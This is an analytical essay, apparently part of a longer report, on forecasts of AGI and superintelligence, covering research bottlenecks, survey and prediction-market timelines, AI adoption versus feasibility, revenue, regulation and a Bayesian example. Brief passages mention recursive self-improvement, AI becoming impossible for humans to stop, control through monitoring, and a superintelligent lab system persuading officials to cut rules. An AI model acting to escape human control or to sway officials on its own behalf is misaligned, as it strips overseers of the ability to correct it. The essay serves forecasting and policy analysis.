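Data is a third possible constraint. Some researchers think most apparent progress in algorithms has been progress in data, such as better filtering of text and better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. AI could help make more practice tasks, but perhaps only for work that a computer can grade.

Any of these shortages could turn an acceleration into what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that half the cost of training a model comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one it can't. Even if AI made the first process free, training would still cost half as much as before, and further progress would depend on the other process. Some algorithms also have natural limits. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

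The acceleration might also be confined to narrow capabilities. AI could become much better at improving algorithms, coding and mathematics without becoming much better at managing people or treating patients. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all fields. Discoveries in the narrow fields might later improve AI in others, for example if AI found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. Until then, research automation could be very fast without producing superintelligence.

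### Routes and obstacles beyond human level

A system that matched human abilities might need decades of further work to become superintelligent, or hardly any. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, discuss four routes from AGI to superintelligence that developers could pursue at the same time.

Developers could continue to scale up. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of hardware and algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. Even if no single model became more intelligent than a person, a company could run enormous numbers of fast copies, and Genewein and colleagues find it hard to see how this would fall short of superintelligence. The argument for feasibility is strong, but it assumes that the growth can continue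 and that more copies produce better work. The second assumption may not always hold, since a million average mathematicians might not prove a theorem that needs one exceptional idea.

Groups of AI systems could partly overcome that problem by specialising and sharing what they learn. Human institutions already do things that no individual could, and AI systems would have the further advantage that developers can copy a system's memory along with its code. But Genewein and colleagues note that present AI teams often gain more from working in parallel than from real specialisation, and it isn't clear how much more a group of nearly identical models can do than a single one.

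A third route is a new method that replaces or substantially changes the large neural networks behind current models. This is the hardest route to forecast, because nobody can estimate when an undiscovered idea will be found. The remaining route is recursive self-improvement, in which models could rewrite their own code, produce better training data for their successors, or form more productive groups.

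Several obstacles could slow progress toward superintelligence. Developers may run out of high-quality human text to train on, although simulations and AI-generated data could replace some of it. The need for money, chips and electricity could grow faster than AI's earnings. Neural networks trained on human writing may also be poor at forming concepts that no human has had, which would matter most for scientific breakthroughs.

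Evaluation may be an especially difficult obstacle. Developers need to know whether a new model is better before they can build on it, and this is harder to determine once its work exceeds what people can judge. METR already has trouble measuring the best models of 2026. AI could help write and grade harder tests, but its errors might then pass unnoticed into the next model. This problem is much smaller in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, so superhuman ability may appear there first.

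Governments or companies could also slow development deliberately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express. A slowdown would delay superintelligence but wouldn't show that it was infeasible. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much each obstacle matters and don't estimate how likely superintelligence is by any date.

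### What forecasters predict

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When AI Impacts asked instead about the full automation of labour, the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Both dates were much earlier than those from the 2022 survey, 2060 and 2164, but they were still 69 years apart.

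AI Impacts defined full automation as the point at which every occupation could be automated, and told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption in both questions. Those 69 years are therefore not an estimate of the time needed for adoption. Sarma and colleagues treat them as one in their summary, where they describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Large language models drafted most of their report, and the people who checked it seem to have missed this mistake.

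The two answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. Some respondents may have pictured real workplaces when they read "full automation of labor", despite the instruction. Others may have found it easier to imagine a machine doing a list of tasks than replacing every surgeon and teacher. Either way, the gap is very poor evidence of how long adoption takes, though it is good evidence that wording affects forecasts.

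The answers are also three years old and predate the agents that now do much of the coding at AI companies. AI researchers know the technology well, but none of them has a record of predicting AGI correctly. Sarma and colleagues add that asking about the same event in different ways can change the answer by 10 to 15 years.

#### Other forecasts and their definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) sets a demanding standard for AGI, defining it as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050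 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) that it arrives by 2050.

The AI Futures Project uses an even higher standard, top-human-expert-dominating AI, which would match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a system could automate almost all remote work if it had enough resources, but the definition doesn't require anyone to adopt it. The group's original *AI 2027* scenario showed AI completing tasks several months long by late 2026 and more than a year long by the end of 2027. The company records Naam examined suggest that this was much too fast for real work, while Mowshowitz argues that METR's estimate of research acceleration at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. Both could be right if AI speeds up research mainly by helping people with many short tasks.

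The table compares these forecasts with two others: one from Metaculus and one from Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Does it require adoption? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | An AI could build its own successor without human help | No | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | AI enters a loop of recursive self-improvement | Only inside AI laboratories | Within 2 to 10 years |
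| Metaculus, early 2026 | A system passes a set of specified tests | No | Median around 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in non-physical occupations | No, but people have to recognise it | Median 2050 for experts, if it arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | No | 50% chance by 2047 |
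| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation could be automated | No, though some respondents may have assumed it | 50% chance by 2116 |

None of the events in the table requires ordinary firms to use AI, so adoption requirements can't explain most of the spread. Some of it comes from how much the AI has to do. Metaculus needs tests that it can settle clearly, and Sarma and colleagues think this sets a lower bar than most definitions of AGI. The two questions from AI Impacts also cover physical work, which the definitions from the Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project leave out. Because both leave it out, the disagreement between those two groups is harder to explain by definition. The AI Futures Project sets the higher standard and still expects much faster progress, so the two groups disagree about the future of AI research itself.

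Whether a forecast's wording includes adoption matters more when people compare the forecast with predictions about the economy. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. In Alexander's median estimates, including adoption adds about a decade. That is much less than the 69-year gap between AI Impacts' two answers, and less than the 17-year gap between the Metaculus date and that of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

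Forecasts from surveys, prediction sites and models of computing growth have all moved earlier since 2020. The Metaculus date, for example, moved from about 2070 to 2033. This agreement is some evidence that progress has been faster than expected, but the forecasts aren't independent, because forecasters see the same new models and read one another's work. They can also make the same mistake, such as relying on benchmark scores that overstate how well AI does open-ended research.

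## Whether adoption and feasibility can be assessed separately

Most forecasts of superintelligence depend on what happens inside a few laboratories, where the people who build a new model are also the first to use it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code and documents much as people at other technology companies did until 2023. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files. The company reports that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code it merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. Among American firms overall, the share using AI at all rose only from about 17% to 25% between November 2025 and October 2026.

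### The case for separation

A laboratory needs computing power, data and researchers to build a more capable model, but it doesn't need insurers or hospitals to have adopted the previous one. If a model could do AI research as well as the best people, its developer could put thousands of copies to work before anyone else knew about it. Low adoption elsewhere is therefore poor evidence that such a model can't exist. High adoption is also poor evidence that one is close, since half the workforce could use AI to draft emails without bringing superintelligence any nearer.

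Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this, since they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* makes separate economic and safety arguments. The economic argument is that better capabilities won't remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can keep AI under control, through measures such as monitoring and limits on access, without first solving alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the two arguments overlap so little that a reader can accept one and reject the other. For example, someone could expect decades of gradual economic change and still fear a system that only one laboratory has used.

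Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes faster improvement in models from the wider effects, which depend mostly on deployment and adoption. It suggests that better capabilities will probably remove fewer of the barriers to those effects than people often assume.

One forecaster's record also suggests that predicting feasibility and predicting adoption require different knowledge. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, published an essay predicting what the world would look like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate but say he mostly got the direction of its social effects wrong, which he conceded in a podcast. One essay is a very small sample, but it shows that someone can predict AI's capabilities well and still misjudge how people will use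 them.

In practice, people's views on feasibility and adoption tend to go together. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* side expects progress to accelerate sharply around the time AI automates AI research and to transform the world within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual growth. They regard the two positions as worldviews that are hard to mix, and say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. But this tendency doesn't rule out fast progress in laboratories alongside slow change everywhere else.

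### Would outside bottlenecks prevent superintelligence?

Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think recursive self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, because AI can't overcome the "external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI systems" by improving its own design. This claim would tie feasibility to adoption, but building and deploying are different activities. A shortage of chips can stop a laboratory from building a system, whereas a hospital's refusal to buy it only stops it from being used there.

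Much of their argument concerns power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. According to *Lab vs. Life*, they note that modern people have far more power than their distant ancestors despite having almost the same genes. On this view, tools and institutions matter more than raw intelligence, and society can limit an AI's power by deciding what it may control.

Suppose a laboratory had a model that beat every team of experts at every intellectual task, but the government didn't let the model control anything. The model would be superintelligent by METR's definition, which compares AI with skilled people, but not by a definition that requires power over the world. The outside limits would have reduced the model's effects without preventing anyone from building it. Under the second definition, the claim is plausible, but it is about effects and has no bearing on feasibility.

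Narayanan and Kapoor also say that many limits on AI's power should be external, which makes part of their thesis a recommendation. *Lab vs. Life* reduces their position to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies. The choice is to keep people supervising AI even when it would be tempting to stop, which societies could do whether or not superintelligence is feasible.

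#### Limits on ability

Some of their claims are about what developers can build. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance makes the outcomes of such tasks partly unpredictable, and that people already perform close to the limit.

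The AI Futures Project accepts that limits exist but sees no reason for them to be at the human level. For example, someone in 1980 might have thought that professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Researchers later identified superforecasters, who did better, and then found ways of combining many people's forecasts that did better still.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this misunderstands what they mean by human ability, which includes the tools people use. Better AI would therefore improve the human side of the comparison too. They also think forecasting differs from chess, where vast calculation gives a computer a decisive advantage. But counting AI among people's tools makes their prediction harder to test. If a human team won only by following its AI's advice, the result would be weak evidence of a limit on AI.

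Newer evidence counts against a human-level limit on persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't quite refute the prediction, because giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests, but it makes it less likely that skilled people have already reached the limit.

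#### Bottlenecks inside the laboratory

The strongest objection to the claim about building is that AI laboratories are themselves adopters. The AI Futures Project argues that they face little regulation, know how to use AI and have a strong incentive to use their newest models immediately. If so, slow adoption by hospitals and courts would do little to slow a feedback loop in AI research. The group adds that a laboratory with superintelligence could use it to address the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

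The group's other key adopters are governments and armed forces. The group cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also cites contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025, though contracts are better evidence of intentions than of use. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument doesn't cover one of the buyers that might move fastest.

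They replied to the group later in 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They explained that they had written little about recursive self-improvement because they don't expect it to overcome the outside bottlenecks. They also said that AI researchers are nowhere close to achieving it, that more basic research problems remain than they had realised, and that the field may be unusually bad at finding new approaches.

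The added points are reasons to expect self-improvement later, but they don't explain why bottlenecks outside the laboratory would stop it once it had begun. In a footnote, they also concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. They had said that an ordinary breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their views, so this makes self-improvement a special case. Evidence from inside laboratories, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, is therefore somewhat relevant to their economic forecast too.

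Other sceptics point to limits within research itself. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that coding assistants are making hard technical problems approachable, but argues that self-improvement won't lead to a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden rise to far greater ability. Sarma and colleagues describe a view that superintelligence could come a decade or more after AI fully automates research, because of shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight. These arguments are about when advanced AI will arrive, and they could be right regardless of how widely AI is adopted.

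Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is therefore much stronger as a claim about AI's power than about building AI. Slow adoption could still delay what laboratories build if they need something that only wide use can supply, most likely money or experience.

### Revenue and computing power

AI companies use revenue to pay for computing power and to persuade investors to fund more. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios (2026) in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. That is more than three times the roughly $20 billion that the company's finance chief gave for 2025. Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters (2026) in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. Both figures are annualised, which means they convert recent sales into a yearly rate, and neither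 is audited.

*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies' planned capital spending is 77% above the previous year's. The two laboratories' combined revenue is less than a fifth of that $725 billion. The comparison is rough, because some of the spending is for other services and both laboratories also get computing power elsewhere. But it suggests that much of the construction depends on profits from older businesses and on what investors expect AI to earn later.

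Revenue can also grow quickly while adoption across the economy grows slowly, because a few heavy users can bring in a lot of money. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled while the share of American firms using AI rose by less than half. The software company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 per developer each month on one coding agent. At that rate, about 6.3 million developers would provide $65 billion a year, even if businesses such as restaurants and hospitals bought no AI products.

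Disappointing sales could still delay more capable systems, and the length of the delay depends on whether spending falls once or grows more slowly from then on. Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Genewein and colleagues. If it fell by half once and then grew at the old rate, it would reach any given level about nine months late. A lasting slowdown would cause a far longer delay, because a hundredfold increase takes about five years at 2.5-fold a year but more than eleven at 1.5-fold. Better chips and algorithms would offset some of the delay.

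The link between adoption and feasibility is probably weak over the next year or two, because companies have already raised much of the money and ordered many of the chips. It should be stronger in the 2030s, when investors will have seen whether customers pay enough to justify the spending. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander notes that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of personal computer companies at the same stage. He also expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028. During a shortage, extra revenue might mostly raise chip prices, so money would matter less than how many chips manufacturers could make.

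### Experience from real use

If Narayanan is right that AI must learn inside real organisations, capability would depend more directly on adoption. *Lab vs. Life* lists several kinds of knowledge that a laboratory may not get on its own. Companies keep some of it as trade secrets, and privacy rules protect some. Much of it, such as how a particular office handles an unusual complaint, was never written down. A model can do well in a bar exam, which mostly tests knowledge of the law, without learning how lawyers deal with a difficult client.

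Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* raises a related doubt about the feedback loop. If models need data that nobody has yet collected, automated researchers might improve the training code and still lack suitable data to train on.

The AI Futures Project replies that the supposed speed limit depends on how much data an AI needs. Self-driving software took many years to learn what some teenagers can do passably after 10 or 20 hours of driving. Much faster learning is therefore possible, and the group sees no reason why AI couldn't learn as fast as people or faster. It also points out that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and that a better learner might get a great deal from them.

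A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post, who had taught people to ride motorcycles, objected that learners make many of the right movements without instruction, perhaps because they reuse abilities they already had for balancing and moving around. If so, a teenager's 20 hours of learning to drive build on years of childhood and a long evolutionary history, so they are a poor measure of how much experience driving requires. The teenager is still good evidence that fast learning is possible, but weaker evidence that developers will soon achieve it in AI.

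An AI laboratory needs examples even if its systems learn from them efficiently, but it may not need many customers to get them. OpenAI already sends engineers to work with customers such as John Deere, and directly with farmers, on tools that recommend how to apply pesticides. A laboratory could learn a lot about hospital work from ten hospitals, even if several thousand others carried on as before. Access to a varied group of partners may therefore matter more than the national adoption rate.

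Some experience takes time to gain, however many customers an AI developer has. Narayanan and Kapoor give drug testing and economic policy as examples of fields where new knowledge may require experiments on people or organisations, and they think societies should not let AI developers expand such experiments rapidly. This could delay medical discoveries made with AI by years. It would slow AI research much less, because many experiments there run on computers and a program can check the result.

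The need for experience therefore probably ties feasibility to adoption weakly in coding and mathematics, and more strongly in medicine or management. *Lab vs. Life* mentions the possibility that an AI with superhuman coding ability would develop general skills that let it learn other work with little feedback. If those skills transferred well, slow adoption would delay superintelligence very little. If they didn't, a laboratory might automate AI research and still be unable to build a system better than the best people in nearly all fields.

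### AI that speeds its own adoption

Capability can also affect adoption, since AGI might largely install itself, as Alexander expects. The AI Futures Project also argues that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at the most cautious. The project cites one study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and another in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

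The figure for doctors is hard to reconcile with the American Medical Association survey, in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The two studies probably counted different uses or covered different kinds of doctors. Both fit the group's broader point that employees can start using a chatbot without waiting for their institution to approve it, but neither shows that hospitals have let AI make decisions.

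*Lab vs. Life* also suggests that start-ups, countries with little regulation and companies willing to ignore rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, might out-compete cautious rivals that refuse to change. This would work best where customers can switch easily. A patient with a local hospital and a fixed insurance plan has fewer options than someone looking for an illustrator.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that installation often isn't what holds an organisation back. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they report that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made efficient, while regulation or other outside limits constrain the rest. In law and research, faster work can simply escalate competition. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many motions, neither necessarily gains. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century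 technology, although the problems this causes are obvious. Even if an AI could write the replacement software overnight, people would still have to fund and approve it.

Liability is a further obstacle, because a doctor who follows bad advice from an AI can still face a malpractice claim. Alexander accepts that regulation could cause long delays, but he expects AI to build a good record first in jobs that need no official approval, and that record to lead to permission elsewhere. This prediction is reasonable for related tasks but less convincing for surgery, where regulators are unlikely to accept a good record in accounting as evidence of safety.

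Capable AI would probably speed up adoption much more in lightly regulated office work than in licensed professions. It is therefore easier to assess feasibility without considering adoption than the reverse. Someone can estimate when AGI will arrive while knowing little about insurers' software budgets, but anyone predicting how fast insurers will adopt AI in 2035 has to consider whether AGI will exist by then. Sarma and colleagues doubt that gradually accumulating evidence can settle this disagreement, because today's adoption data come from systems that can't do much of their own installation.

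### Public reaction and regulation

Governments can slow development, adoption or both, depending on what they regulate.

| Measure | Direct effect on arrival | Direct effect on adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on new data centres | Delays it, because training needs computing power | Slows it, because running models needs computing power too |
| A pause on training more capable models | Delays it | Small for models already on sale |
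| Strict liability rules for medical AI | Small | Slows it in medicine |

Gallup found that 80% of American adults want the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly as a result. This is weak evidence of what voters would accept, because survey respondents give up nothing by agreeing. The cancellation of American data centre projects after local opposition is stronger evidence because it removed planned computing capacity, although some of the developers may have built elsewhere.

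An international pause would have a larger effect, but it is hard to achieve. Alexander sees a 15% chance that negotiations would produce a well-designed pause if the United States decided today that it wanted one and approached China. His estimate of 40%, mentioned earlier, covers any time before AI becomes impossible for humans to stop. It is presumably higher partly because a frightening event could change people's minds.

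He calls such an event a warning shot, meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that scares people as much as the September 2001 attacks or the start of the COVID-19 pandemic did. He puts the chance of one before that point of no return at 50%. One reason he isn't more confident is that people may be slow to let AI control important systems, so superintelligence could exist in a laboratory before AI controlled enough to cause a visible accident. If he is right, slow adoption could leave laboratories freer to continue. Fast adoption might provoke more resistance, especially from workers who lost their jobs.

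The public can have reason to react to AI before it is widely used. Unreleased models have already affected outside organisations, so some harms don't depend on diffusion.

Politics may be the strongest of these links, but its direction is uncertain. Strict general regulation would slow both the arrival of advanced AI and its adoption, so the two would tend to be late together even if neither delayed the other. Backlash could have the opposite effect if fast adoption provoked it and it led to a pause on development.

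### How much slow adoption should change a forecast

People who expect superintelligence also disagree about how closely capability and adoption are connected. According to Sarma and colleagues, those who predict a gradual takeoff generally expect a close connection. The researcher Paul Christiano, for example, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. On that view, AI weaker than AGI will already have transformed the economy by the time AGI arrives. People who predict a rapid takeoff think the decisive progress could happen inside a laboratory while the economy changes little.

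A calculation with invented numbers shows how this affects the value of adoption data. Suppose a forecaster thinks early and late arrival of AGI are equally likely, and then learns that firms are adopting AI slowly. Suppose also that slow adoption has a probability of 0.6 if AGI will arrive early and 0.8 if it will arrive late. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of early arrival is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 43%

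The forecaster should lower their probability that AGI is near slightly, from 50% to 43%, because slow adoption is a little more likely if AGI is far off but would be common in either case.

Fast adoption would be more informative in this example because it is less expected. Its probability is 0.4 if advanced AI arrives early and 0.2 if it arrives late, so observing it would raise the chance of early arrival from 50% to 67%. A forecaster who treats slow adoption as evidence of late arrival therefore has to treat fast adoption as evidence of early arrival.

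Counting the same evidence repeatedly would exaggerate the change. If three surveys provided independent evidence of this strength, the probability of early arrival would fall to 30%. But three surveys of how many firms use AI in the same year mostly measure the same thing, so the probability should be much closer to 43%.

The result changes a great deal if adoption and capability are more closely connected, or if the forecaster learns something more specific. Each case in the table starts from 50%, and all the probabilities are illustrative.

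| What the forecaster assumes or learns | Probability of this evidence if arrival is early | Probability if arrival is late | New probability of early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption is slow, mainly because of law and liability | 0.75 | 0.8 | 48% |
| Adoption is slow, as in the example above | 0.6 | 0.8 | 43% |
| Adoption is slow, and laboratories need revenue from ordinary firms to keep expanding | 0.4 | 0.8 | 33% |
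| Adoption is slow, and AI has to learn most work from wide use | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| AI laboratories stop finding new uses for AI in their own research | 0.1 | 0.5 | 17% |

Moving down the table would be justified if laboratories were cutting chip orders because of disappointing sales, or if new models improved at office work only after long use in many offices, and experience with a few partners wasn't enough. The reason for slow adoption would also matter. If firms had reorganised their work, trained their staff and obtained permission, and then given up because the AI kept making mistakes, that would be much stronger evidence against the early arrival of advanced AI than a low adoption rate alone.

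The last row describes a different kind of slow adoption. AI laboratories have the skills, the permission and the strongest motive to use their own models. If they tried to hand over more of their research to the models and couldn't, the most likely explanation would be that the models weren't good enough.
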